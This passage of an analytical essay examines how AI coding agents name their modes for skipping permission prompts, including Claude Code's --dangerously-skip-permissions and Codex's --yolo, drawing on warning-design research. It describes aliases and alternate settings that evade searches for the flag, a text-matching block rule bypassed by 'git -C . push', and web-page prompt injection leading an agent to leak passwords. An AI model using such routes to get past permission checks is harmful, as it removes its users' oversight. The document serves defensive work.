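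Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained in public why it chose "dangerously," and outsiders disagree about the reason. Composio's *Claude Code's --dangerously-skip-permissions* says Anthropic put the word there on purpose, while Dubey (2026), in *Claude Code -- dangerously-skip-permissions Explained*, says the company didn't pick the name to scare people. Anthropic may well have borrowed the word from React, but the resemblance doesn't prove that, or show whether Anthropic wanted a name that frightens, one that is easy to search for, or both.

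Programmers are now arguing about the name of Claude Code's flag as they did about React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. Fisher, in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, worries more about engineers who don't use the flag than about those who do, because someone who relies on the prompts soon approves one harmless-looking step after another. Like React's property, the flag has a single name for both safe and unsafe uses.

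An alarming name can lead people to ask what an option does, but they may get a wrong answer. The guide *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, which a team wrote for beginners, includes the flag in the command beginners use to start Claude Code on their first day. It calls the name "alarming on purpose" and reassures readers that the flag skips the prompts for reading files but not the review of code edits. In fact, the flag skips the prompts for edits too, so beginners who trusted the guide would expect a check that doesn't happen.

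### What a search for "dangerously" misses

The alarming words in React and Rust appear in source code, where colleagues can review them and software can scan for them. A flag typed into a terminal usually leaves nothing to review. Often the only person who sees its name is the one typing it, who has already decided to use the mode.

People also avoid long names. Willison called Claude Code's flag "a bit of a mouthful" and said "YOLO mode" for the rest of the talk. According to Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions* (2026), the flag has no official short alias, so users make their own. The blog skeptiklog (2026) describes a popular one, `clauded`, which looks like a typo for `claude`.

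Users can also turn on the mode through options that don't contain the word "dangerously". Morph notes that `--permission-mode bypassPermissions` does the same thing as the long flag, and Composio gives a setting that makes the mode the default for every session. The table shows which options a search for "dangerously" would find.

| How the user turns the mode on | Does a search for "dangerously" find it? |
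|---|---|
| `claude --dangerously-skip-permissions` | Yes |
| `claude --permission-mode bypassPermissions` | No |
| `bypassPermissions` as the default mode in a settings file | No |
| `clauded` | Only in the file where the user defined the alias |
| `codex --dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` | Yes |
| `codex --yolo` | No |

An administrator could search for all the official spellings but would miss an alias that a user made up. Anthropic warns of a similar weakness in Claude Code's rules for blocking commands, which also match text. A rule against commands that begin with `git push` doesn't catch `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic therefore tells users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for limits that have to hold.

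When a script or an automated test system starts the agent, nobody is there to read the flag's name. According to skeptiklog, users often combine the flag with `-p` for these runs, which makes Claude Code carry out one task without a conversation. Morph adds that Claude Code doesn't show its usual first-time warning in these runs.

But if a team stores its scripts with the rest of its code, a reviewer can question the flag when somebody adds it, and an automatic check can reject it. The long name can then serve the same purpose as `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. People who run a downloaded script without opening it won't see the name. Neither will the victims of malware that has used such flags to start coding agents already installed on their computers.

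### How administrators can forbid the mode

An organization can avoid the spelling problem by banning the mode itself. In Claude Code, an administrator does this by setting `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode` to `"disable"`. This works in any settings file, but Anthropic recommends using the managed settings, which the organization controls and users can't override. A separate setting, `disableAutoMode`, turns off the reviewed mode, so an administrator can forbid the unsupervised mode and still let a second model review actions in the user's place.

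The ban applies to the mode itself, so it should work equally well whether someone starts it with the long flag, a private alias or a line in a script. It doesn't rely on anyone noticing or fearing a word, and neither the setting nor the mode's internal name contains "dangerously."

An administrator who bans the mode on every machine also blocks people who would have used it in a container, as Anthropic advises. The setting affects only Claude Code, so a company whose programmers also use Codex has to deal with `--yolo` separately.

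## Why have products renamed these modes?

Some current names replaced older ones. Cursor used to call its unsupervised mode "YOLO mode," and Codex had a flag called `--full-auto` until August 2026. A vendor might drop a name because it was inaccurate or sounded too flippant for business customers, because the mode itself had changed, or because the vendor wanted people to use a different mode. Vendors seldom give the reason. The table shows three replacements.

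| Product | Old name | Replacement | Date | Reason the vendor gave | Did the behavior change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | "YOLO mode" | "Auto-run" | By June 2025 | None known | Unclear |
| Codex | `--dangerously-auto-approve-everything` | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` | Mid-2025 | None for the wording | Yes, because the old flag hadn't worked |
| Codex | `--full-auto` | `--sandbox workspace-write` | April to August 2026 | To steer users toward explicit settings | No, for scripts that follow OpenAI's advice |

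### From "YOLO mode" to "Run Everything"

There is little evidence about why Cursor renamed YOLO mode. In the forum thread *Where is the YOLO mode configuration in 1.0?*, a user of version 1.0 can't find the setting that lets Cursor run commands automatically. Someone replies that YOLO mode is now called "auto-run mode" and has moved to the Chat tab, but doesn't give a reason for the new name or mention whether the mode works differently.

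People kept asking for the old name. In the thread *How to use/enable YOLO Mode?*, a hobbyist testing version 1.2 asked how to turn on the mode after seeing others mention "YOLO." The first reply wrongly gave the new name as "auto apply," and a later one corrected it to "Auto-run."

The hobbyist had also expected YOLO mode to accept all the agent's edits, but Cursor kept working without stopping and still left edits to accept. The old name had suggested that the mode did more than it did, and the new one was bland enough for someone answering questions about it to get it wrong. This is only one conversation, but it shows a problem with renaming that is unrelated to risk. The hobbyist had learned the old name from other users, and Cursor couldn't change what they called it.

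Cursor seems to have kept the warning when it renamed the mode. The hobbyist claimed to know the risk, but the first reply still recommended reading the note about it in Cursor's settings.

"Auto-run" is the more informative name, since it at least indicates that something will run automatically. It became less useful once Cursor had another mode that also ran things automatically. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* announced that mode in version 3.6. Commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, and others run in the sandbox if they can. Everything else goes to a second model, which can allow the action, have the agent try another approach or ask the user. Cursor promised longer runs with fewer prompts and "safer execution."

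Cursor may now use the name "Run Everything" because it distinguishes the mode from "Auto-review" much more clearly than "Auto-run" would. This is a guess, since the announcement doesn't mention "Run Everything."

### How "full auto" came to mean the default

The `--full-auto` flag kept the sandbox on for as long as it existed, although its name suggests that it removed every limit. The name is easier to understand alongside the other approval modes in an apparent copy of Codex's source code from April 2025, *core-agent-ide/codex-cli/src/cli.tsx*. In "suggest" mode, Codex asked the user about everything. In "auto-edit," it approved its own file edits but asked about commands. In "full-auto," it approved both, as long as the commands ran in the sandbox.

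The name was fair on that scale, because "full" meant both edits and commands rather than edits alone. It did not describe how much of the computer the agent could reach. OpenAI also mentioned the sandbox when it introduced the mode to new users, but a user who saw the flag on its own in a script or blog post did not have that context.

OpenAI then rewrote Codex in Rust and gave it separate settings for the sandbox and for approvals. The old scale disappeared, and `--full-auto` became shorthand for one combination of the new settings.

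| Date | What `--full-auto` did |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Ran edits and commands in the sandbox, and asked only after failures |
| Mid-2025 | Let the agent write in the project folder, and asked after a failure whether to retry without the sandbox |
| March 2026 | Let the agent write in the project folder, and asked before edits elsewhere or network access |
| About April 30, 2026 (version 0.128.0) | Still worked in scripts, with a warning that it was on its way out |
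| August 7, 2026 (version 0.147.0) | Nothing, because Codex no longer accepts it |

The mid-2025 behavior comes from *feat*, the change that also introduced the long bypass flag. According to a comment in the code, some of the failures were harmless. For example, a search command reports a failure when it finds no match, and Codex could mistake this for the sandbox blocking the command and ask the user about it. Someone who took "full auto" literally and left it unattended could have returned to find it waiting for an answer.

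In August 2025, OpenAI added an approval setting called `on-request`, in which the model decides whether to ask the user. The release notes, reposted as NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.15.0*, describe it as a balance between asking after failures and never asking. For any folder the user marked as trusted, the same release paired `on-request` with the sandbox that allows writing in the project folder.

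By March 2026, `--full-auto` set the same combination. OpenAI's *Codex*, the product's documentation, listed the two in a single table row, with `--full-auto` and no flag as alternatives. Despite its name, the flag changed nothing in an interactive session in an ordinary project under version control.

### How OpenAI retired it

The `--full-auto` flag still made a difference in scripts. Programmers use `codex exec` to run Codex in automated jobs, where it starts in a read-only sandbox. Adding the flag let it write in the project folder.

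That probably explains why OpenAI retired the flag in two steps. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The --full-auto Deprecation*, interactive sessions stopped accepting it in version 0.128.0. It still worked in scripts, but OpenAI advised against using it. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* described `codex exec --full-auto` as a compatibility flag that printed a warning, and recommended `--sandbox workspace-write` for new scripts.

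In the release notes for Codex 0.128.0, reposted by NewReleases, OpenAI said its reason was "steering users toward explicit permission profiles and trust flows." A permission profile is a named set of limits on files and network access. A trust flow is the step in which Codex asks whether the user trusts a project before loading the project's settings.

Secondary accounts disagree about when the flag was deprecated and when it was removed, and some of the disagreement is between articles by the same writer. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) dates the deprecation to version 0.138 and the removal to 0.147.0. His *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* correctly dates the deprecation to version 0.128.0 but puts the removal in a test version of 0.152.0.

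OpenAI removed `codex exec --full-auto` in version 0.147.0, according to its own release notes, which are also on NewReleases and list the removal as change number 36054. Vaughan's article about 0.152.0 cites the same change number but attributes it to the wrong release. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.147.0-alpha.3* (2026) recorded that the flag had already disappeared from a test version on July 31.

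The wrong version number in Vaughan's article on the deprecation does little harm, but the article also misstates the flag's effect. Vaughan claims that `--full-auto` turned off both the sandbox and the prompts, which is what `--yolo` does. OpenAI's March 2026 documentation contradicts this, as does Vaughan's later article, which describes the sandbox as on. A programmer who believed the first account and wanted an old script to keep working as before might replace `--full-auto` with a setting that removes the sandbox, giving the script far more access than it ever had.

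Vaughan, who writes about Codex regularly, took "full auto" to mean no limits. The name does suggest that and may have caused the mistake, but the mistake may have had another cause, and one writer's reading can't show how most users understood the flag.

### A "dangerous" flag that did nothing

Early Codex had a flag called `--dangerously-auto-approve-everything`. In the April 2025 code, the help text lists it under "Dangerous options" and describes it as skipping all confirmation prompts and running commands without a sandbox. OpenAI meant it only for short-lived local testing.

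According to a comment in the code, `--full-auto` would take priority over the dangerous flag, so a user who typed both would get the safer behavior. But the lines that choose the approval mode never check whether the user typed the dangerous flag. Anyone who did would get the mode in their settings file or, if they hadn't set one, "suggest," the most cautious of the three modes.

blocksorg (2025), an automated coding account, described this fault in June 2025 and proposed a fix in a separate copy of the project. The fault affected people who ran Codex in containers that lacked the Linux features its sandbox needs. They used the flag to get around the sandbox, and Codex still stopped with an error that sandboxing wasn't supported. For a while, then, the most frightening name in Codex belonged to an option that changed nothing.

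The Rust version introduced `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, which did work. Its name is also more accurate, because "auto-approve everything" mentions only approvals, although the old flag was supposed to remove the sandbox too. The same change deleted a small function that a programmer had noted "conflates sandbox policy and approval policy and should go away." OpenAI's programmers were evidently trying to keep the two controls separate, which is probably why the new name lists both, though OpenAI didn't explain the wording.

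OpenAI had just replaced a vague name with a precise one when it added `--yolo`, a shorter alias that was vaguer than either. The change that added it, *feat*, consists of the alias and no explanation, and its title contains only a drawing of a terminal prompt.

The two names have since come to cover more behavior. Codex normally refuses to work outside a Git repository, which OpenAI says is meant to prevent destructive changes. In January 2026, *fix(exec): skip git repo check when --yolo flag is used (#9590)* made the flag skip that check in scripts as well, to match "user expectations." Users had previously needed a second flag for this. By March 2026, `--yolo` also made Codex search the live web by default. Without the flag, Codex normally searches a stored index, which OpenAI describes as less exposed to prompt injection.

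The long name covers neither of these effects. It was an exact description when OpenAI introduced it, but the option now does more than the name describes. `--yolo` can't go out of date in this way because it never described anything specific.

### New modes beside the old ones

Anthropic left Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag unchanged and instead added a reviewed mode, with a friendlier name, for people who had been using the flag. The first line of *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives the flag's full name and calls auto mode "a safer long-running alternative" to it.

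In the announcement, Anthropic said people skip the prompts because they can't start a large task and walk away when Claude Code keeps stopping to ask, as it does with the usual settings. Anthropic called auto mode a "middle path" between those prompts and none. It also warned that the second model might let some risky actions through, and it still recommended an isolated environment.

At first, users had to pass the `--enable-auto-mode` flag before they could choose auto mode. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode. Anthropic changed the default for everyone else without taking anything away from users of the dangerous flag.

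OpenAI made a similar case for Auto-review, its reviewed mode for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that before Auto-review, users chose between frequent approvals and "Full Access," which removed friction "at the expense of oversight." The post appeared on April 30, 2026, around the same time as the release that deprecated `--full-auto`.

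Auto-review was awkward to turn on. According to Daniel Vaughan's account of version 0.147.0, three settings had to be consistent, and a user who missed one went back to approving actions manually. The new flag `--approve-for-me` replaced those settings. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.147.0-alpha.6* (2026) describes the flag as sending approval requests to automatic review, with the sandbox still limiting writes to the project folder.

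"Approve for me" is clearer than "full auto" or "YOLO" because it indicates that somebody or something is still approving actions, though it leaves out that the approver is another model.

`--approve-for-me` doesn't seem to be a new name for `--full-auto`, although it arrived in the same release that removed the older flag. According to the release notes, users of `--full-auto` should switch to `--sandbox workspace-write`, which involves no reviewer. Vaughan does present the change as a renaming, with a before-and-after example. But that example uses `--approve-for-me` and `--sandbox` together, which, according to Tech Dev Notes, Codex didn't allow in a test version four days earlier.

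### Old names in new places

A vendor can remove a name from its product faster than from its own documentation. In May 2026, after OpenAI had deprecated `--full-auto`, a sample script in one of its guides still contained the flag, followed by `--sandbox workspace-write`, which made it unnecessary. In September, a month after OpenAI removed the flag, the Chinese version of its *non interactive mode* documentation still described it as available. Anyone who copied the flag into a script would have got an error.

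Third-party software also keeps old names in use. agentabi, a program that lets other software control several coding agents in the same way, has its own option called `full_auto`. For Claude Code, that option used to add `--dangerously-skip-permissions` to the command. agentabi's *Changelog* (2026) records a switch in late April to `--permission-mode bypassPermissions`, "matching the modern CLI interface." The switch removed the word "dangerously" from the command without changing what the agent was free to do.

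The same release of agentabi ran Codex with OpenAI's own `--full-auto`. "Full auto" therefore meant a sandboxed preset in Codex and skipping the permission prompts in the other agent. OpenAI deprecated its flag a few days later.

Some users use the name "YOLO" for products that never used it themselves. In *feat(claude-code): add yoloAlias option*, tmaier (2026) added a setting, off by default, to a package that installs Claude Code in development containers. When the setting is on, typing `yolo` starts Claude Code with `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`.

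That flag only adds the unsupervised mode to the menu, so a person who types `yolo` expecting the prompts to stop will still get them until they change modes. The alias is much milder than it sounds, except for its effect on plan mode.

### Which motives fit

Steering is the best-supported motive because two vendors stated it. Anthropic promoted auto mode as the safer choice for people who used the dangerous flag, and OpenAI used the word "steering" in its release notes.

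But OpenAI deprecated `--full-auto`, which already had a sandbox, and kept `--yolo`, which had neither a sandbox nor prompts. OpenAI still listed `--yolo` in the command reference in September 2026. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to move people out of the riskiest mode, it would have made more sense to deprecate `--yolo` first.

Vaughan says `--yolo` could stay because its name makes the risk self-evident, though OpenAI hasn't given this reason. Another explanation is that `--full-auto` had become redundant. It duplicated the default in interactive sessions and a short sandbox option in scripts, so OpenAI could remove it without taking any ability away from users, whereas `--yolo` does something the defaults don't.

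Accuracy is a good explanation for both Codex replacements, although OpenAI never gave it as a reason. OpenAI did use the word "explicit," which is close in meaning. Readers can tell from `--sandbox workspace-write` what the agent may change, even if they don't know that Codex once had three approval modes. Accuracy and steering are hard to separate here because OpenAI was steering people toward settings whose names describe what they do.

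Changes in behavior explain few of the new names. `--full-auto` kept its name when it switched from asking the user after failures to letting the model decide when to ask. `--yolo` also kept its name when it began skipping an extra check. The only clear case of a new name arriving with new behavior is the early dangerous flag, which began to work when it was renamed. Users therefore can't rely on a familiar name to tell them that a mode is the same after an update.

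The remaining explanation is corporate tone. People would probably think of it first for Cursor, since a company that sells to large employers might not want a menu item named after a joke about recklessness. Cursor has published nothing that confirms this. "Auto-run" also describes the mode better than "YOLO mode" does, so accuracy would explain the change just as well.

Other vendors' choices suggest that concern about tone doesn't generally explain the renaming. OpenAI added `--yolo` to a product that already had a serious name for the same mode, and its documentation uses the joke name in ordinary sentences. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also offers `--yolo`. Google dropped "YOLO" when it replaced Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI, but the new flag begins with "dangerously," an unlikely choice for a company trying to sound reassuring.

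## What can the word "dangerously" convey?

The flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` works like a short warning label. "Dangerously" is the warning, and "skip permissions" describes the action. Researchers have tested warnings on tools, chemicals and medicines for decades, and their results show roughly how much one alarming word can do by itself.

### From seeing the word to acting on it

Michael Wogalter, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, helped develop the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which divides how a warning works into stages. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a message that goes from a source, such as a manufacturer, through a channel, such as a label, to a person. That person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it and care enough to act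 on it. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter) splits noticing into two steps, because attention has to turn to the warning and then stay there. It also includes the surroundings, such as other people and other text nearby. A failure at one stage can prevent the later ones.

Suppose a developer wants Claude Code to fix the failing tests in auth.ts while she has lunch. A colleague has messaged her the command `claude --dangerously-skip-permissions`.

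If she types the command, she has to spell out "dangerously," so she can hardly miss the word. Wogalter and colleagues cite experiments in which people noticed, remembered and obeyed a warning more often when they had to physically handle it to use the product. But she may well paste the command from the chat, or later hide the word behind an alias.

Next she has to work out what the danger is. She could take "skip permissions" to mean that the agent stops asking for permission, or that it bypasses the operating system's rules about who may open which file. If she looks the flag up, the official reference, as Morph quotes it, describes it as "Skip permission prompts." She then knows what the flag does, but still has to figure out what could go wrong.

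She also has to believe that the danger applies to her, which depends partly on whom she trusts. Anthropic's warning reaches her inside a command recommended by a colleague, who has perhaps used it for months without trouble. Her own experience will matter later, since people who know a product well tend to see less risk in it and are less likely to follow its warnings.

Even if she believes the warning, she has to weigh it against the effort of working safely. In an article, Anthropic's engineers call the flag "unsafe in most situations," but they also describe sandboxing as "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Skipping the prompts needs no maintenance, and setting up a container could take her longer than fixing the test.

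The last stage is behavior, where the flag differs from most product warnings. Someone who heeds a warning about fumes puts on a mask, but a developer who heeds this one may type the same command inside a container. If she types it on her laptop instead, there is little else to stop her. According to Anthropic, the flag overrides the default mode in her settings files when a terminal session starts.

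"Dangerously" can help her at two of these stages, by catching her attention and by making the risk more believable. It can't explain the risk or make a container easier to set up.

### How people rate "danger," "warning" and "caution"

In the United States, the ANSI Z535 standards govern the signal words on safety signs and product labels. A signal word marks a text as a warning and indicates how serious the hazard is. Smith (2010), in *On-product Warnings as Reminders*, quotes the definitions of "danger," "warning" and "caution" from the 2002 edition, and Atlas Copco's *Safety Signal Words*, a page from a manufacturer's manual, adds "notice."

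| Signal word | Harm if nobody avoids the hazard | How likely the harm is |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Death or serious injury | It "will" happen |
| Warning | Death or serious injury | It "could" happen |
| Caution | Minor or moderate injury | It "could" or "may" happen |
| Notice | None to people | Not part of the definition |

By these definitions, "dangerously" is far too strong for a coding agent's flag, because the usual losses are files, passwords and working time. MySafetySign's *Definitions for Danger, Warning, Caution Signs that follow ANSI Z535 Standards* gives "notice" as the preferred word for matters other than personal injury. It also allows "caution," without the triangular alert symbol, for hazards that can damage only property.

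Harm is possible, but the word also overstates how likely it is. Every product stayed within bounds in most runs, even on the tasks that Qu and colleagues built to tempt agents.

Anthropic had no reason to follow a standard written for physical products, and few programmers will have read it. How programmers understand the word matters more. In *Communicating Severity of Hazard with the Signal Word on a Safety Sign*, Jensen and McCammack (2004) asked 59 college students to rate how severe a hazard each of five words suggested. The students rated "deadly" the most severe, followed by "danger", then "warning" and "caution" in a tie, and finally "notice".

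Other studies have found much the same order. In their review, Wogalter and colleagues report that people nearly always rate "danger" highest and "notice" lowest of the four standard words, while the difference between "warning" and "caution" is less clear. *Chinese perceptions of implied hazard for signal words* had 120 people in mainland China rate 16 Chinese signal words, and their ratings were similar to those of Americans. However, Wogalter and colleagues also cite a study in which Spanish speakers did not understand English signal words well. A flag has the same English spelling for every user, so some users may not understand "dangerously".

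Young, Frantz and colleagues (2002), in *Safety Signs & Labels*, are more skeptical that people reliably rank "danger," "warning" and "caution" the way the standard does. They also point out that the US road safety agency, when it wrote rules for air bag labels, rejected the idea that consumers distinguish "warning" from "caution." Both reviews agree that people blur these two words, so they probably perceive the standard's four levels as about three.

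A programmer who sees "dangerously" will therefore probably take the risk to be serious. This is an inference from "danger" on signs to an adverb in a command, where the word may also remind the programmer of React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. The studies measured only how serious a word sounds, and a reader can rate "danger" near the top of the scale without knowing whether it refers to electricity, poison or deleted files.

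### Ratings and behavior

A signal word makes people say they would be more careful. In *Printed Warning Statements and Signal Words on Intended Carefulness*, participants read a hazard statement and an instruction, and they rated their intended carefulness higher when a signal word came first. "Deadly" raised the ratings more than "danger."

What people say they would do is a poor guide to what they do. In an experiment by Smith-Jackson and Durak, described by Young and colleagues, 37 people mixed what they believed were chemicals. Gloves and goggles were on the table, and a sign on the wall told them to wear both. Some had a sign in plain black text, and others had the same text on an orange background under the word "WARNING." None of them looked at the sign before starting to mix. Yet when asked afterward how likely they would be to wear the gear, on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the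 orange sign 87.6 and the plain one 69.1.

In terms of Wogalter's model, the warning failed at the first stage, so its wording had no effect. The same happens when a developer pastes a command without reading it.

Young and colleagues collected several comparisons of plainer signs with ANSI-style signs, which have a signal word and usually color or a symbol. In one, researchers watched 420 racquetball players near a sign about protective eyewear, and 10% complied with each version. Between 1991 and 1994, Ford changed the seat belt label in its Escort cars to follow the ANSI standard more closely. In crash records, 58% of people were wearing the lap belt in both the 1991 and the 1994 cars.

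None of these studies was designed to test the standard, and the reviewers had run some of them. Most also changed the color, the symbol and the signal word together. Changing all three should have favored the ANSI-style signs, though, so the lack of an effect is informative. However, Wogalter and colleagues cite experiments in which adding a signal word made a warning more effective. On balance, a signal word reliably changes how dangerous people think something is, but it changes what they do about it much less reliably.

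### What a full warning adds

Wogalter and colleagues divide an effective warning into four parts. The signal word attracts attention and indicates the level of hazard. The other three parts identify the hazard, describe the consequences of exposure and explain how to avoid it.

They recommend making each part of a warning explicit. "Severe lung injury can result" is better than "You could be injured," and a label should name the type of mask or gloves to wear, not just "protective equipment." They link explicit warnings to a better understanding of the hazard, stronger intentions to be careful and more use of protective gear. A writer can leave out a part if the others make it obvious.

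One of the studies in Young and colleagues' review shows that a warning with a hazard and an instruction can change behavior without a signal word. Shaver and Braun put up a scaffold in front of three neighboring doors and watched 4,620 people choose one. Significantly more people avoided the doors with the hazard when a sign read "Overhead Construction Please Use Center Door" than when there was no sign. Adding the word "CAUTION," a colored border and a symbol did not make the sign more effective.

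In a master's thesis supervised by Wogalter, Smith tested the opposite case, a signal word with hardly anything after it. Smith had 187 students install memory in an old Macintosh computer. Static electricity from a person's hand can damage the parts, so the risk was to equipment, as it usually is with a coding agent. The students saw the relevant pages of the manual for either 15 seconds or five minutes, then spent ten minutes choosing a laptop from advertisements before installing the memory without the manual.

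Some students found no label inside the computer. Others found a full label with "CAUTION," a symbol for static electricity and three illustrated instructions, or the same label blurred so that the instructions were unreadable. The rest found only "CAUTION" and the sentence "Incorrect installation can damage your computer." Smith counted how many of three precautions each student took: unplugging the computer, setting up a support foot and wearing a wrist strap that drains static.

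| Label inside the computer | Average precautions taken, after 15 seconds with the manual | After five minutes with the manual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| "CAUTION" and a vague consequence | 0.39 | 1.22 |
| Full label, blurred | 0.56 | 1.85 |
| Full label, readable | 1.29 | 2.39 |

The vague label did no better than no label. Students who saw it took slightly fewer precautions, though that difference could be due to chance. The readable label was clearly better than all the others.

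This was partly inevitable, because the readable label listed the steps Smith was counting. But the students who had five minutes with the manual had time to learn those steps, and a general caution still didn't prompt them to take more of them. Like that caution, "dangerously" in a flag warns people that something could go wrong but doesn't include how to prevent it.

Instructions are also limited because people don't always follow them. Averaged over both reading times, about 80% of the students with the readable label unplugged the computer, but only about 35% wore the wrist strap. Smith notes that the strap is more trouble than gloves, for example, because the user has to wrap it around the wrist and clip the other end to metal. Running an agent in a container is a similar precaution, and many people will skip it even if a warning names it clearly.

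More text doesn't always help either. In an experiment by Frantz and colleagues, also in Young's review, people had to remove an ANSI-style label before they could open a filing cabinet. Of 84 participants, 82 noticed the label and none reported reading all of it. Only 14 loaded the bottom drawer first, as the label instructed, and 10 of those had read none of it.

### A warning that programmers followed

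Racquetball players and psychology students may not behave like programmers. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment closest to the case of a coding agent. They emailed 38,533 invitations to contributors to public Python projects, advertised in forums, and got 53 usable participants. Almost all were professionals, and they averaged about 16 years as developers.

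Gorski and colleagues gave each participant two short tasks, which were to generate an encryption key and store it safely, and to encrypt some text. They asked participants to imagine that the code was for an app used by people who document pollution and child labor in dangerous places, where someone might seize and hack their devices. Everyone used PyCrypto, a Python library that still offers several outdated encryption methods. A random half got the ordinary version, and the rest got one that printed a warning whenever their code ran successfully but used a weak method.

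The warning began with a red "WARNING" and named the weak method. It showed the file and line of the problem and explained that the data might leak. Then it gave secure code to use instead, explained how to turn the warning off and linked to further reading. It therefore had all four parts, and its instruction was code the programmer could copy.

The warning appeared in 11 of the completed tasks, and the programmer made the code secure in 8 of them. With the ordinary library, 22 tasks had weaknesses that would have triggered the warning, and the programmer fixed them in only one. Everyone who saw the warning remembered it. Some copied the suggested code, and others switched to a different secure method. In the three tasks that stayed insecure, one programmer tried to suppress the warning and the others ignored it.

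A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, even with only eleven tasks. Five other people saw a warning and quit the study, so the true rate of compliance could be lower. Gorski and colleagues doubt that the warning drove them away, because many more people quit without seeing one.

The evidence on understanding is mixed. In the encryption task, everyone who saw the warning judged the security of their final code correctly, compared with 66% of comparable cases in the group with the ordinary library. In the key storage task, that group did better.

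The experiment can't show what the word "WARNING" contributed, because no group saw it without the rest. It does show that experienced programmers will act on a warning that tells them what to change. Three things made that easier than heeding a flag's name:

- The warning appeared only when the code really was weak, whereas "dangerously" is always part of the flag.
- The secure code did the same job as the weak code and took a small edit. Moving an agent into a container takes more work.
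- Many of the programmers probably didn't know their method was weak. Someone who types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` has usually already decided to get rid of the prompts.

Participants were also seeing the warning for the first time, so the experiment doesn't measure habituation, the decline in attention as people see a warning repeatedly.

In a follow-up study, *Listen to Developers!*, Gorski, Acar and colleagues (2020) asked 25 professional developers in focus groups what a terminal warning should contain. They settled on five core elements, the first being a classification of the message. Programmers apparently want something like a signal word as one part of a longer message.

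### Three names scored against the four parts

The table shows how well each name conveys the same four parts of the warning. "Yes" means a newcomer could learn that part from the name alone, and "partly" means they could guess some of it. The scores are judgments, since nobody appears to have tested these names on users.

| Part of the warning | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | `--yolo` | "Run Everything" |
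|---|---|---|---|
| Signal word | Yes | Partly, for readers who know the slang | No |
| Hazard | Partly: some permission step is gone | No | Partly: the agent runs whatever it chooses |
| Consequence | No | No | No |
| Instruction | No | No | No |

Anthropic's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag conveys risk best, mostly because of the word "dangerously". "Skip permissions" is rated only "partly" because it names the missing safeguard but doesn't mention that the agent will change files without asking. The name has still misled people, including the team that promised a review of edits in its beginners' guide.

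"Run Everything" describes the agent's behavior more fully than `--yolo` does, but a newcomer with a failing test could think it means running all the tests. Neither name indicates that Cursor and Codex also turn off the sandbox in these modes.

None of the names includes a consequence or an instruction. Wogalter and colleagues would accept leaving these out if both were obvious, as they are with a sharp knife. An experienced programmer can probably guess that an agent running commands unchecked might delete something, but few newcomers would guess that a sentence on a web page could make the agent send their passwords to a stranger. The instruction is even less obvious, because someone who takes "dangerously" seriously might just watch the screen more closely, which is often too slow to stop a deletion.

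### A notice for the start of a session

A program can print the missing parts when it starts. For Claude Code, a short notice might read:

With the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, Claude Code will change files and run commands on a machine without asking the user. It could delete files for good, and a web page could trick it into sending out the user's passwords. Users should run this mode only in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords and only a copy of their code. On their everyday computer, they should quit and start `claude` without the flag.

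The first line gives the signal word and the hazard, the second gives the consequences, and the last two give the instructions. "Warning" fits better than "danger" because the harm is possible, not certain. ANSI would prefer a milder word for a risk to property, but people hardly distinguish "warning" from "caution," so the choice between them probably makes little difference.

The notice specifies a container or virtual machine instead of using Anthropic's phrase "isolated environments," for the same reason that a label should specify a type of mask. It also mentions passwords because a container holding credentials would protect the laptop's files but not the accounts those credentials open.

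The last line copies the most useful feature of Gorski's warning, a safer alternative that the reader can use immediately. Claude Code now normally starts in its reviewed mode, so a developer who only wanted fewer interruptions would get most of what she wanted by starting it without the flag.

Claude Code's existing first-time warning asks users to accept responsibility for anything that goes wrong, but they also need to know how to prevent it. The program also saves the answer, so a developer who accepted the warning in a container in March won't see it on a laptop in June if the two share settings.

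Printing the notice at every launch would solve that problem, but people would soon learn to ignore it. It would be better to print it only when it applies. Claude Code can already recognize some sandboxes, so it could skip the notice inside those and show it everywhere else. The check would sometimes be wrong, since it can't recognize every kind of container or tell whether one holds a working password. But the notice would be more like Gorski's warning, which appeared only when there was something to fix.

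### What doesn't fit in a flag

Anthropic's flag is 30 characters long, counting the hyphens. A flag with all four parts of a warning might be `--danger-no-prompts-can-delete-files-or-leak-passwords-use-only-in-container`, which is 76 characters. Almost everyone would replace it with an alias after a day or two and stop seeing the warning.

A flag that people are expected to type has room for perhaps two of the four parts. Anthropic chose a signal word and a partial description of the hazard. It could have replaced the signal word with an instruction, as in `--no-prompts-container-only`, which is three characters shorter than the current flag. The studies by Smith and by Shaver and Braun suggest that this might be a good choice, because in both, people acted on the instruction and the word "caution" added little or nothing.

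But a short instruction can also mislead. Someone could easily read "container only" as a promise that the program will create a container or refuse to run outside one. A full sentence would prevent that misunderstanding, but a flag is too short for one. It is also too short to state conditions, and the advice about this mode depends on what the container holds and what it can reach.

A flag also has to keep the same spelling everywhere, or scripts that use it will stop working. But the program that reads the flag can fit its warning to the situation, because at startup it can check which folder it is in, whether the operating system is confining it, and whether a person is at the terminal.

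## What happens to a warning that is seen every day?

A developer who starts Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` every morning sees the same warning each time and will probably notice it less and less. In Wogalter's model, this habituation is a failure of attention, so choosing a better word may do little to prevent it.

### How researchers measure habituation

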